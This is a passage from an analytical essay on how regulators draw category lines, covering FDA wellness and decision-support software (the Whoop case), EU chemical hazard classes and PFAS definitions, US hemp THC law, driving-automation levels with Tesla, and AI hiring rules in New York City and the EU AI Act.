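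There is a good case for the change on single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one answer was a device, while software that listed several could be exempt. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics argued that this forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even when medical guidelines pointed to one treatment. A developer might add a worse option just to keep the product from counting as a device, which helps neither the doctor nor the patient.

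One concern is that people tend to trust a machine's answer too readily, and a single answer gives a busy doctor less to consider. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, think the FDA has at times been too conservative in overseeing low-risk software, but they still warn that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance also leaves open how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". In practice the developer makes this decision first, and the FDA learns of it only if it checks.

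Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the FDA sorts medical software by its use, regardless of the technology inside. A large language model that drafts radiology summaries falls in the same category as a simple template-filling program if both do the same job for the same reader. A category based on use can't become outdated as AI improves the way a compute threshold can. But it gives the FDA no reason to look harder at a tool just because the model behind it has become much more capable.

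### Whoop's blood pressure feature

Whoop, a Boston company, sells a screenless wristband that tracks sleep, strain and recovery. In 2025 it was selling a version with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the wearer calibrates it once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, the software estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, and displays the usual two numbers (SGB Media, *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*). Whoop said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

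Whoop had not asked the FDA for permission. It told the agency in a letter of 2 June 2025 that the feature was for wellness, was not intended to diagnose anything and fell under the Cures Act exclusion for lifestyle software. The FDA disagreed and sent the company a formal warning on 14 July.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) to Whoop shows how the agency applies its intended-use test. Under FDA regulations, a product's intended use depends on "objective intent", which inspectors may infer from the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale, so the label alone does not settle it. Whoop's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and its blood pressure feature displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. FDA had also cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned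 hypertension. It argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer could not change the product's intended use. The agency cited people using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers had failed.

The FDA added that the feature was not low-risk in any case. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who had hypertension. If a doctor then got a high reading, doctor and patient might both attribute it to nerves about being in the clinic and delay treatment, and untreated hypertension can lead to a stroke or heart attack.

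Whoop refused to switch the feature off, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. The company compared the feature with the breathing-rate tracking that many wearables offer without clearance. In September the FDA hardened its position, announcing that blood pressure products could not be wellness products at all, according to Troutman's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*. Four months later it reversed itself. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the example of a wristband, much like Whoop's, that assesses activity and recovery, reports blood pressure among other measurements, and counts as a low-risk wellness product provided its blood pressure values are validated.

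The case ended on 17 June 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the FDA wrote that it would not enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", citing Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling and the new guidance. The letter doesn't list the changes. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, had compared Whoop's web pages in January and found little difference beyond the removal of "medical" and "clinical grade" from descriptions of the feature. Whoop may have made more changes by June. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reports that the changes satisfied the FDA's requirements for wellness devices.

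### Correction or escape?

The answers to the four questions about risk, evidence, who asked and reversibility are mixed here. The danger the FDA described in July 2025, a falsely reassuring number, was just as real in January 2026, and the guidance cites no study showing that wrist estimates had become more accurate. The FDA dealt with that danger by requiring makers to use their own tests or published research to validate any readings that resemble clinical ones. This is sensible, but the agency doesn't intend to examine wellness products, so in practice the maker judges whether its own validation is good enough.

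Politics also played a part, though nobody has shown how large. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) recounts that weeks before the warning letter, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables and named Whoop among them. Whoop appealed to Kennedy directly as well as working through the agency. Karow, a medical-device consultant, had expected the appeal to fail because Aktiia and Apple had obtained clearance for their own blood pressure features.

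Still, the FDA's original argument was weak. Karow observes that if any measurement used in diagnosis makes a product a device, then a bathroom scale is a device, because weight is "inherently associated" with obesity. That reading would leave almost nothing of the exclusion Congress wrote. The FDA's position was also unfair in practice. Gonzalez and Newberger say that small companies that cautiously asked the FDA about their products often learned that the products were devices, while large technology companies sold similar heart-rate monitors without review. The new guidance treats both alike, and the FDA can revise it without Congress if wrist readings start to mislead people. On balance, the change looks like a reasonable correction of an overbroad category, though the FDA made it hastily and with less evidence than the thyroid specialists had.

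### How far intended use can reach

The test's strength is that a company can't avoid it with a disclaimer. The feature's colour-coded gauge and its claim to be "medical-grade" suggested a different purpose from the one stated on Whoop's website. Karow finds further evidence in the pricing, since Whoop sold blood pressure readings only in its most expensive subscription, bundled with features the FDA had cleared as medical devices.

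But a maker can change a product's stated intent without changing the product. The January 2026 guidance excludes products that claim clinical accuracy or medical grade, so a maker can delete the claim without changing the sensor, the algorithm or the number on the screen. The argument for regulating wording is that wearers may face less risk from a wrong reading if the wording stops them from relying on it, but how many people it stops is unknown. The FDA's letter gave no figures for how many Whoop members were monitoring their hypertension, and Karow thinks the agency relied too much on anecdotes.

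The test is also hard to apply when a product turns a measurement into advice. Under the new guidance, a wellness product may suggest that the wearer see a health professional when a reading falls outside a range "appropriate for general wellness use", but it may not call the reading abnormal, name a disease or use a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger say nobody has defined such a range, and they expect that advice to see a doctor without a reason will confuse wearers.

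Changing the definition of a disease can change which products count as medical devices. Suppose a wristband suggests a visit to the doctor whenever the upper blood pressure number reaches 130. In November 2017, a new guideline lowered the US threshold for hypertension from 140 to 130, so the FDA could now treat that message as applying a clinical threshold and the wristband as a device. The agency has already cited the guideline in its warning to Whoop, as a reason that readings taken outside the clinic matter.

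## Chemicals: hazard classes and substance definitions

A 2008 EU regulation sorts substances into hazard classes, such as "flammable" or "carcinogenic", and other EU laws attach their own duties to those classes. This link is deliberate, whereas a committee of heart specialists can change which wristbands need the FDA's permission without meaning to.

A hazard is a harm that a substance can cause. Risk also depends on how, and how much, people are exposed to it. Caustic soda burns skin, and that hazard is the same in a sealed drum as in an open bucket, but the bucket is far riskier. Hazard classes don't account for exposure, so regulators don't have to predict how every buyer will use a chemical. However, some products carry warnings even though they expose nobody to the chemical.

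The hazard class for cancer has categories for known (1A), presumed (1B) and suspected (2) human carcinogens. These rank substances by strength of evidence, not potency, so a well-studied weak carcinogen can rank above a little-studied strong one.

The regulation requires labels and safe packaging, but most of the heavier consequences come from other laws. EU law generally bans the sale of known and presumed carcinogens to the public. Cosmetics makers may use a suspected carcinogen only if the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety has found that use safe. Waste that contains 1% or more of a suspected carcinogen counts as hazardous. Changing a substance's category therefore changes which cosmetics and waste rules apply to it, and the classifying committee may never have discussed those rules.

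### Titanium dioxide in court

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). The risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) supported only the "suspected" category. The Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders that were at least 1% particles of 10 micrometres or less, small enough to breathe in. The classification required a warning label but did not ban the pigment, according to the trade magazine European Coatings.

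Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment asked the EU's General Court to annul the classification. They mainly challenged a single study in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumours. If the rats had inhaled more dust than their lungs could clear, the tumours might be weak evidence about titanium dioxide in particular. Lung overload depends on the volume of the dust. The committee had calculated that volume from the dust's weight and the density of single particles, but the particles form clumps that contain gaps. If half of each clump were empty space, for example, the dust would fill twice the volume the committee had calculated.

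In November 2022 the General Court accepted this criticism and annulled the classification. A second, broader reason, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), was that the law covers only substances with an "intrinsic property to cause cancer". In the judges' view, the quantity of dust in the lungs caused the tumours, and other dusts that dissolve poorly would have the same effect.

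That reasoning would shift the boundary between hazard and risk. Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general who advised the higher court on the appeal, answered that the amount someone breathes has no bearing on a hazard class, and that a hazard can come from a substance's physical form as well as its chemistry. This seems right, since asbestos is dangerous largely because of the shape of its fibres, and that is no reason to leave it unclassified. The manufacturers still had a point, but it supports a different remedy from the one they wanted. If any fine, insoluble dust can overload a lung, the rule should cover all such dust, not only titanium dioxide.

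The Court of Justice dismissed appeals by France and the Commission on 1 August 2025. It held that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density figure was correct, because that is a scientific question. It still upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to consider every factor relevant to the study's reliability. It did not rule on what counts as an intrinsic property. The labelling duties ended at once, as the German testing institute eco-INSTITUT (2025) told its customers.

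Companies on the winning side interpreted the outcome broadly. The manufacturers' association, TDMA (2022), said after the first judgment that the court had ruled that titanium dioxide "is not a category 2 carcinogen". The final ruling supports only the narrower claim that ECHA's committee had assessed the evidence badly. pinfa, a trade group for flame retardants, says in *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled* that the judgment is significant for all minerals, including talc, that regulators might otherwise classify because of small particles alone.

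The powder is as risky as it was before, and the companies that sell it asked for the change. Similar facts counted against the PT Cruiser. But the manufacturers had to identify a specific scientific mistake and defend their criticism in public against a government and the Commission, which is much harder than making a car's seats removable. The ruling also leaves room for a new proposal that takes clumping into account, although the General Court's unresolved view of "intrinsic" would leave its prospects uncertain.

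### How many PFAS are there?

Classifying one substance can also leave out closely related ones. This has been the main difficulty with PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that many of them, or the compounds they turn into, persist in the environment almost indefinitely.

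Concern in the early 2000s centred on two of them, PFOA and PFOS. Companies replaced these with similar compounds. The American manufacturer Chemours, for example, replaced PFOA with GenX, which was later found in drinking water in North Carolina. This is avoidance by design when a company does it to escape a rule, but a chemist looking in good faith for a safer ingredient may make the same swap. In either case, regulators have to start again with the new compound. Treating the family as one category avoids this, provided that someone can define what belongs to it.

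The OECD tried to settle the question in 2021. PFAS Central's *[OECD Report] Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2021) quotes its definition, under which a PFAS is, with a few exceptions, a fluorinated substance with "at least one fully fluorinated methyl or methylene carbon atom". A single carbon atom with three fluorine atoms, or two if it is in the middle of a chain, is enough, as long as it has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached.

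In early 2020, TURI (2020), a toxics institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, noted that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not adopted a definition of PFAS, but that Congress had just written one into a defence law. Like the OECD's, that definition was broad, requiring "at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom". The EPA's toxics office then chose a narrower definition, centred on two neighbouring carbon atoms, one with at least two fluorines and the other with at least one. A 2023 reporting rule added two less common structures.

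Trifluoroacetic acid is a PFAS under the OECD's definition but not under the EPA's rule. It has two carbon atoms, one with three fluorines and one with none. The OECD requires only one fully fluorinated carbon, while the EPA's rule excludes the compound because the neighbouring carbon has no fluorine. The compound forms when certain refrigerants and pesticides break down, and it accumulates in water. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, also has a single carbon with three fluorines, so it too is a PFAS under the OECD's definition but not the EPA's.

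| Category | Substances covered | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | More than 7 million | Structures in PubChem, a public database that includes many molecules nobody sells |
| Proposed EU restriction, close to the OECD wording | About 14,000 | Synthetic chemicals across nearly all industries |
| EPA reporting rule of 2023 | At least 1,462 | Substances that the EPA identified as reportable |

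These figures don't directly measure strictness because they count different things. An environmental group citing seven million and a manufacturer citing about a thousand may be describing much the same market.

The OECD's *Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* defines PFAS by molecular structure so that anyone can apply the definition. It also gives users a method for making "their own categorisation based on their needs", so classifying a substance as PFAS was never meant as a finding of harm. The EPA defended its narrower definition as focusing on the substances most likely to persist and to reach people. Chemical manufacturers also argue that PFAS differ too much for one rule, since a solid fluorinated plastic in a pipe seal doesn't move through groundwater as PFOA does.

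In 2025 Gabriel Sigmund and other environmental researchers who favour the OECD's broad definition of PFAS published a statement against a project to redefine the term at IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical names. They feared that a new definition would serve economic or political interests and lend scientific authority to weaker rules. Their fear is reasonable, but a law doesn't have to restrict everything the OECD's definition covers, since a legislature can accept that fluoxetine is a PFAS and still exempt medicines.

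The EU is trying to restrict making, selling and using PFAS as a group, with exemptions (derogations) for particular uses. Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed the restriction in 2023. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a law firm's summary, calls it the most comprehensive yet proposed under the EU's chemicals law. ECHA's risk assessment committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. The committee found existing rules insufficient and asked that exempted users write plans for managing their PFAS, label consumer products and report emissions.

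Later that month, ECHA's other committee, which weighs costs and benefits, agreed a draft opinion that also supports the restriction with targeted exemptions. The consultation on that draft closed on 25 May, and ECHA (2026) expected the final opinion by the end of the year. The Commission must then draft a law and put it to the member states, so no EU-wide ban on the whole group is in force.

So broad a category creates a lot of work on exemptions, because each one needs evidence on whether an alternative exists, what it costs and how long a switch would take. ECHA lists eight sectors, including printing, explosives, military equipment and some medical uses, that came up in comments on the proposal but that the committees did not evaluate in detail. The countries that proposed the restriction did assess those sectors, so companies in them could face a ban that rests largely on its proposers'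 own analysis.

The two governments' choices of definition are also surprising given what each rule requires. The EPA applied its narrow definition to a rule that only asks companies for information, where including a harmless substance adds little more than paperwork. The EU has applied its broad definition to a near-total ban, where a mistake can close a factory. Exemptions make the EU's choice workable. The EPA's choice is hard to defend on cost alone, because regulators learn least about the substances a reporting rule leaves out.

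### One form of THC

American hemp law had the opposite problem, because it defined hemp by the level of a single molecule. Hemp and marijuana are varieties of the same plant, *Cannabis sativa*. Marijuana is a controlled drug mainly because of delta-9 tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the compound that causes most of the high. In 2018 Congress took hemp out of drug law and defined it as cannabis, including its extracts and derivatives, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight.

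Delta-8 THC is intoxicating, like delta-9, and differs from it in the position of one chemical bond. Hemp makes very little delta-8 but plenty of cannabidiol (CBD), which doesn't intoxicate, and farmers grew a great deal of hemp for CBD. When the CBD market began to collapse, processors started converting CBD into other intoxicating compounds that the delta-9 limit didn't cover, according to Meldrum and Rumley (2026) of the National Agricultural Law Center. The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025) describes gummies, drinks and sweets sold nationwide, some in packaging that resembled familiar snack brands.

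The delta-9 limit was also loose because it was a percentage of dry weight. A packet of ten gummies with a dry weight of 4 grams each could contain 120 milligrams of delta-9 THC, or 0.3% of the total, and still pass as hemp. Colorado, where marijuana is legal under state law, treats 10 milligrams as one serving, so the packet would hold twelve servings.

The courts applied the definition as written. AK Futures, which sold delta-8 vaping products under the brand name Cake, sued a wholesaler for selling counterfeits. The wholesaler replied that nobody can hold a trademark in an illegal product. The Ninth Circuit's *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC* (2022), a summary of the appeals court's decision, reports that the judges held that the products appeared to be lawful hemp and found no intention in the text to legalise only industrial hemp. Miller Nash's *The Ninth Circuit Leaves Open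 the Delta-8 THC Legal Loophole* quotes their conclusion that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake."

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tried to narrow the category by interpreting the hemp exception to cover only chemicals that occur naturally in the plant, which would leave out THC-O, a compound that cannabis doesn't produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) reports that another federal appeals court rejected this interpretation. The agency had good safety reasons for it, but the statute's wording gave it little support, so only a new statute could bring these products back under drug law.

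### Congress rewrites the definition

Congress passed that statute on 12 November 2025 as part of a government funding act. According to Roll Call's *Stopgap funding bill’s hemp troubles aren’t over* (2026), the Republicans who helped write it included Representative Andy Harris and Senator Mitch McConnell, who had championed the legalisation of hemp in 2018. The changes were due to take effect one year later, but on 2 September 2026 President Trump signed another funding act that postponed most of them to 11 December. Only the ban on compounds that the hemp plant can't produce began on 12 November.

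| Question | Under the 2018 definition | Since 12 November 2026 | From 11 December 2026, unless Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which THC counts towards the 0.3% limit? | Delta-9 only | Delta-9 only | All forms, including the acid (THCA) that heat turns into delta-9 |
| Can a product contain cannabinoids that cannabis can't produce? | Yes, by the appeals court's reading | No | No |
| Can it contain natural cannabinoids that someone made outside the plant? | Yes | Yes | No |
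| How much THC can a finished product contain? | No limit per container | No limit per container | 0.4 milligrams per container, counting similar compounds |

Intoxicating delta-8 products mostly stayed legal under federal law through November because the cannabis plant can produce delta-8, even though factories make nearly all of what people buy. *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026), from the campaign group NORML, names THC-O and HHC as the compounds affected so far. HHC is harder to classify than THC-O because some chemists have reported traces of it in cannabis seeds and pollen. The act gave the FDA 90 days to publish a list of every cannabinoid that the plant can produce, but the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) notes that the agency had still not done so on 28 September,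 more than seven months after the deadline.

In early December it was still undecided whether the remaining changes would take effect. Harris has argued that intoxicating products are putting children in hospital, and several state attorneys general opposed any delay. The industry would rather have rules on age, testing and labelling than a ban. *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal* (Angell, 2026) reported on 24 November that the administration wanted the next funding bill to protect certain products, while 14 Republican senators urged Trump to let the ban proceed. *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban* (Angell, 2026) reported that a week later hemp farmers from 13 states were asking for another delay.

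The rewritten definition corrects a real mistake, since delta-9 had proved to be a poor proxy for intoxication, but it goes further than necessary. Under it, the ten gummies that could lawfully hold 120 milligrams of delta-9 could hold only 0.4 milligrams of all THC combined, 300 times less. Some CBD products that contain the plant's other compounds would also exceed the limit and legally become marijuana, although people buy them for CBD. Trump acknowledged this in an executive order in December 2025, a month after signing the act, and told officials to work with Congress on a fix.

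### One molecule, a family or an effect

A definition that names one molecule is the easiest to apply, because a laboratory can measure the molecule and a judge has little to interpret. But chemists can also work out from the definition which change to the product will take it outside the rule. A legislature then has to act again for each substitute, which took seven years in the case of hemp.

Defining a family of chemicals by its structure covers substitutes that nobody has invented yet. It also shifts the burden of proof from officials to manufacturers. Under a rule that lists single substances, officials must build a case against each new one while sales continue, whereas a rule that covers the family keeps a product off the market until its manufacturer justifies an exemption. The family rule protects the public better when most members are harmful or long-lasting, but it is unfair to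 makers of harmless members who can't afford to argue for an exemption, some of them small firms with no lawyer in Brussels. Drafters of US bills on superintelligence face a similar choice between a narrow term and a broad one.

Congress also defined a category by effect. The 2025 hemp limits count THC and any other cannabinoid that the health secretary determines has "similar effects" or is marketed as having them. This test comes closest to what worried lawmakers, and a company can't avoid it by moving a chemical bond. Like the FDA's intended-use test for wristbands, it covers a company's advertising as well as its product. But intoxication is much harder to establish than a percentage, because someone has to test the compound on people or animals, or infer its effects from users' reports, and then decide how similar the effects must be to count.

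An effect-based definition therefore depends heavily on the agency that applies it. The FDA had to publish a list of cannabinoids with THC-like effects by the same 90-day deadline, but by late September it had not published that one either. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that the FDA and the DEA have the staff to enforce the new limits widely. A shop owner can look up delta-9 on a laboratory certificate, but without the FDA's list, they have no official way to find out which other compounds on the certificate count.

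## AI systems classed by how much a human still decides

Many AI rules depend on how much of a decision a person still makes. A company testing a self-driving car may need a permit that an ordinary driver doesn't. An employer may have to audit a program that rejects job applicants, but not one that only sorts their files. Software has no equivalent of the chemical structure that lawmakers can use to define PFAS, and proving a program's effects takes time.

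There are good reasons to regulate an AI system less strictly when a person makes the final decision. That person can notice a mistake before it does harm, and other laws already apply to them. For example, drivers need licences, doctors can lose theirs, and a rejected applicant can sue an employer who discriminates. If a machine decides alone, it may be unclear whom to hold responsible. Congress relied on human checking when it exempted medical software whose recommendations a health professional can independently review.

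A person can have the final say over a system's decisions without checking them carefully. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who studies each case might catch 90 of the mistakes, while one who has a few seconds per case and approves everything catches none. If a rule considers only whether a person has the final say, both arrangements fall into the same category, so a company could move its system out of the stricter category by hiring the second reviewer, without making anyone safer. Human review also becomes a less reliable sign of careful checking as the software improves, because a reviewer who hasn't seen a mistake for months has little reason to keep looking.

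### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, has graded driving automation from 0 to 5 since 2014 in its standard J3016. The car takes over more of the work at each level, according to SAE's one-page chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) and the older summary *Automated Driving*.

| Level | Example | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble |
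|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic emergency braking | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Lane centring, or cruise control that adapts to traffic | Driver and car | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Both of these at once | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Driving itself in a traffic jam | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Local driverless taxi | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | The same, everywhere and in all conditions | Car | Car | Car |

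The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, according to SAE's chart, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Level 3, you are not driving until the car prompts you to take over. The two cars might move identically for an hour, but at Level 3 the car, rather than the person, is supposed to notice a lorry stopped in the road ahead.

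The level depends on what the manufacturer designs the feature to do, so an outsider can't always determine it by watching the car. A driverless taxi being tested with a safety driver aboard already counts as Level 4. SAE meant the levels as technical descriptions with no legal force, but lawmakers adopted them. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5.

### Tesla's Level 2 feature

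Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving. In late 2020 it gave some customers a test version that could steer through city streets. California required a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test an autonomous vehicle on the state's roads, and permit holders had to report collisions and any time a test driver took over. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2* reports that the DMV emailed Tesla to make sure it wasn't testing without the proper permit.

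Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, replied that the feature was firmly at Level 2 and "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition". Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that a November 2020 letter listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In a December letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla said it expected no change that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system". The DDT, or dynamic driving task, is SAE's term for steering, controlling speed and watching the road. The finished version would therefore also be Level 2.

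Tesla argues that the level depends on who is responsible for watching the road. The driver keeps that responsibility, so the driver is driving, however much the car steers. J3016 supports this reading. Tesla's message was also safer for owners, because the car could not recognise a fire engine and calling the feature Level 3 would have implied that they could look away.

However, the argument rests on what drivers are supposed to do, and it treats a customer as an adequate safeguard. A company trialling a driverless taxi puts a trained driver aboard to catch errors, but the taxi still counts as Level 4 because its maker intends it to drive alone. Tesla gave the same job to customers, and its feature counted as Level 2 because Tesla told the DMV that it did not intend this software to drive alone. In both cases other road users shared the street with unfinished software, but only the taxi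 company had to report to the DMV.

State senator Lena Gonzalez asked the DMV whether the trials were a danger to the public. She said she could not vouch for the online videos of Tesla's cars or judge the system's overall safety. In January 2022 the journalist Andrew J. Hawkins reported that the DMV was "revisiting" its opinion that it did not need to regulate the feature. At the time, more than 60 companies held permits to test autonomous vehicles in the state.

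In its case against Tesla, the California DMV in December 2025 adopted an administrative law judge's conclusion that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" are misleading names for driver-assistance features and violate state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The DMV added that Tesla could take "simple steps" to pause the decision and resolve the matter.

This ruling depends on Tesla's classification, since the names mislead buyers only if the car still needs a driver. A more accurate name could make drivers more attentive and their role less nominal. But changing the name doesn't bring the feature under the testing rules, so the DMV gets no new reports on how the software performs.

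### Crash reports for Level 2

Federal crash reporting covers systems on both sides of the line between Levels 2 and 3. In 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting that covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 driver assistance.

Manufacturers must report certain crashes if the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* lists crashes that killed someone, put someone in hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A Level 2 feature may switch off, or a frightened driver may grab the wheel, just before impact, so an order that covered only crashes with the feature on at impact would miss many of the most informative ones.

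The order applies whether the driver or the software was at fault, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by blaming the driver. The order can apply this broadly partly because filing a report takes little effort. Requiring a testing permit for every car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control would burden millions of ordinary drivers, whereas requiring a form after a serious crash does not. The reports cover crashes but not miles driven, so they can't be used to compare the safety of different companies' features.

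In April 2025 NHTSA amended the order for the third time, with effect from 16 June. It kept the order's structure but significantly eased some of the reporting duties. For example, makers of Level 2 cars no longer had to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Some people had expected the agency to repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers develop faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process".

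Dropping minor crashes is defensible if they reveal little, but a car that needed towing after hitting a barrier may have the same software fault as one that killed its driver. Fatal crashes are also rare, so investigators learn faster when they can study less serious ones too.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had said it would propose a rule in November 2025 to make it permanent. In a 2026 paperwork filing, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, still describes the order as requiring reports on Level 2 systems.

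### Hiring in New York City

Investigators can at least examine a car after a crash, but when a manager rejects a job applicant, outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the manager or a program made the decision.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated employment decision tools. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the start of the definition, which covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. The law then narrows this very broad category to tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement in hiring or promotion.

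An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The research institute Data & Society commented on a draft of the city's rule for implementing the law. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

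The city's final rule defined "substantially assist or replace." A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Under the second test, one percentage point can decide whether the law applies. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a program's rating of their CV (34%), an interview (33%) and a work test (33%). The law applies because the rating counts for more than either of the others. If the employer gives the interview 34% and the rating 33%, the law doesn't apply. An applicant whose CV the program rates 10 points too low loses 3.4 points in the first case and 3.3 in the second. The employer might have changed the weights to avoid an audit or because it trusts its interviewers, and no one could tell which from the ranking.

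In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues studied how employers responded. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites and job postings of 391 employers and found published audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These low figures are an example of the "null compliance" that California's report on frontier AI warned about. The law lets each employer judge whether its managers or its software made the decisions and doesn't require anyone to record that judgement, so the figures don't show that the other employers broke the law.

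Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. US employment practice treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over whether the law covers them could also explain the pattern. A company with a bad result has a strong reason to reconsider whether it is covered.

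State auditors later checked how well the city enforced the law. According to RiskTemplate, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies, while State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same number. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department struggled most to identify violations when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

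The 17 cases are potential violations, and some of the companies may have good explanations. But a gap of 17 to one suggests that the city had been accepting what companies published, or did not publish, without checking much further. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department also relied heavily on complaints and has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Complaints are weak evidence here because applicants who don't know that a program screened them won't complain about it.

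### The EU's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems first by purpose. It lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and treats systems intended for those uses as high-risk. Their makers must meet requirements including accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain why adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. A person's involvement can't change what the system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

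Article 6(3) does let some systems out if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. In the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
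- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. In hiring, a program that converts CVs to a common format could be exempt, but one that ranks applicants could not, however much weight the employer gave the ranking.

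The draft guidelines also cover companies that split a system into harmless-looking parts. One module might extract facts from a CV, a second compare them with the job description and a third draft a shortlist. If the modules' combined output influences the decision, the Commission would assess them as one high-risk system, even if some would be exempt alone. The same applies to AI agents that work together. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

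How people use a system still matters, but its provider (the company that develops it or has it developed) must decide before the product goes on sale whether its task is merely preparatory. A program that highlights passages in a CV may look preparatory to its provider. If recruiters read only those passages, the program influences who gets an interview, and the provider may not know.

### What the record of an exemption contains

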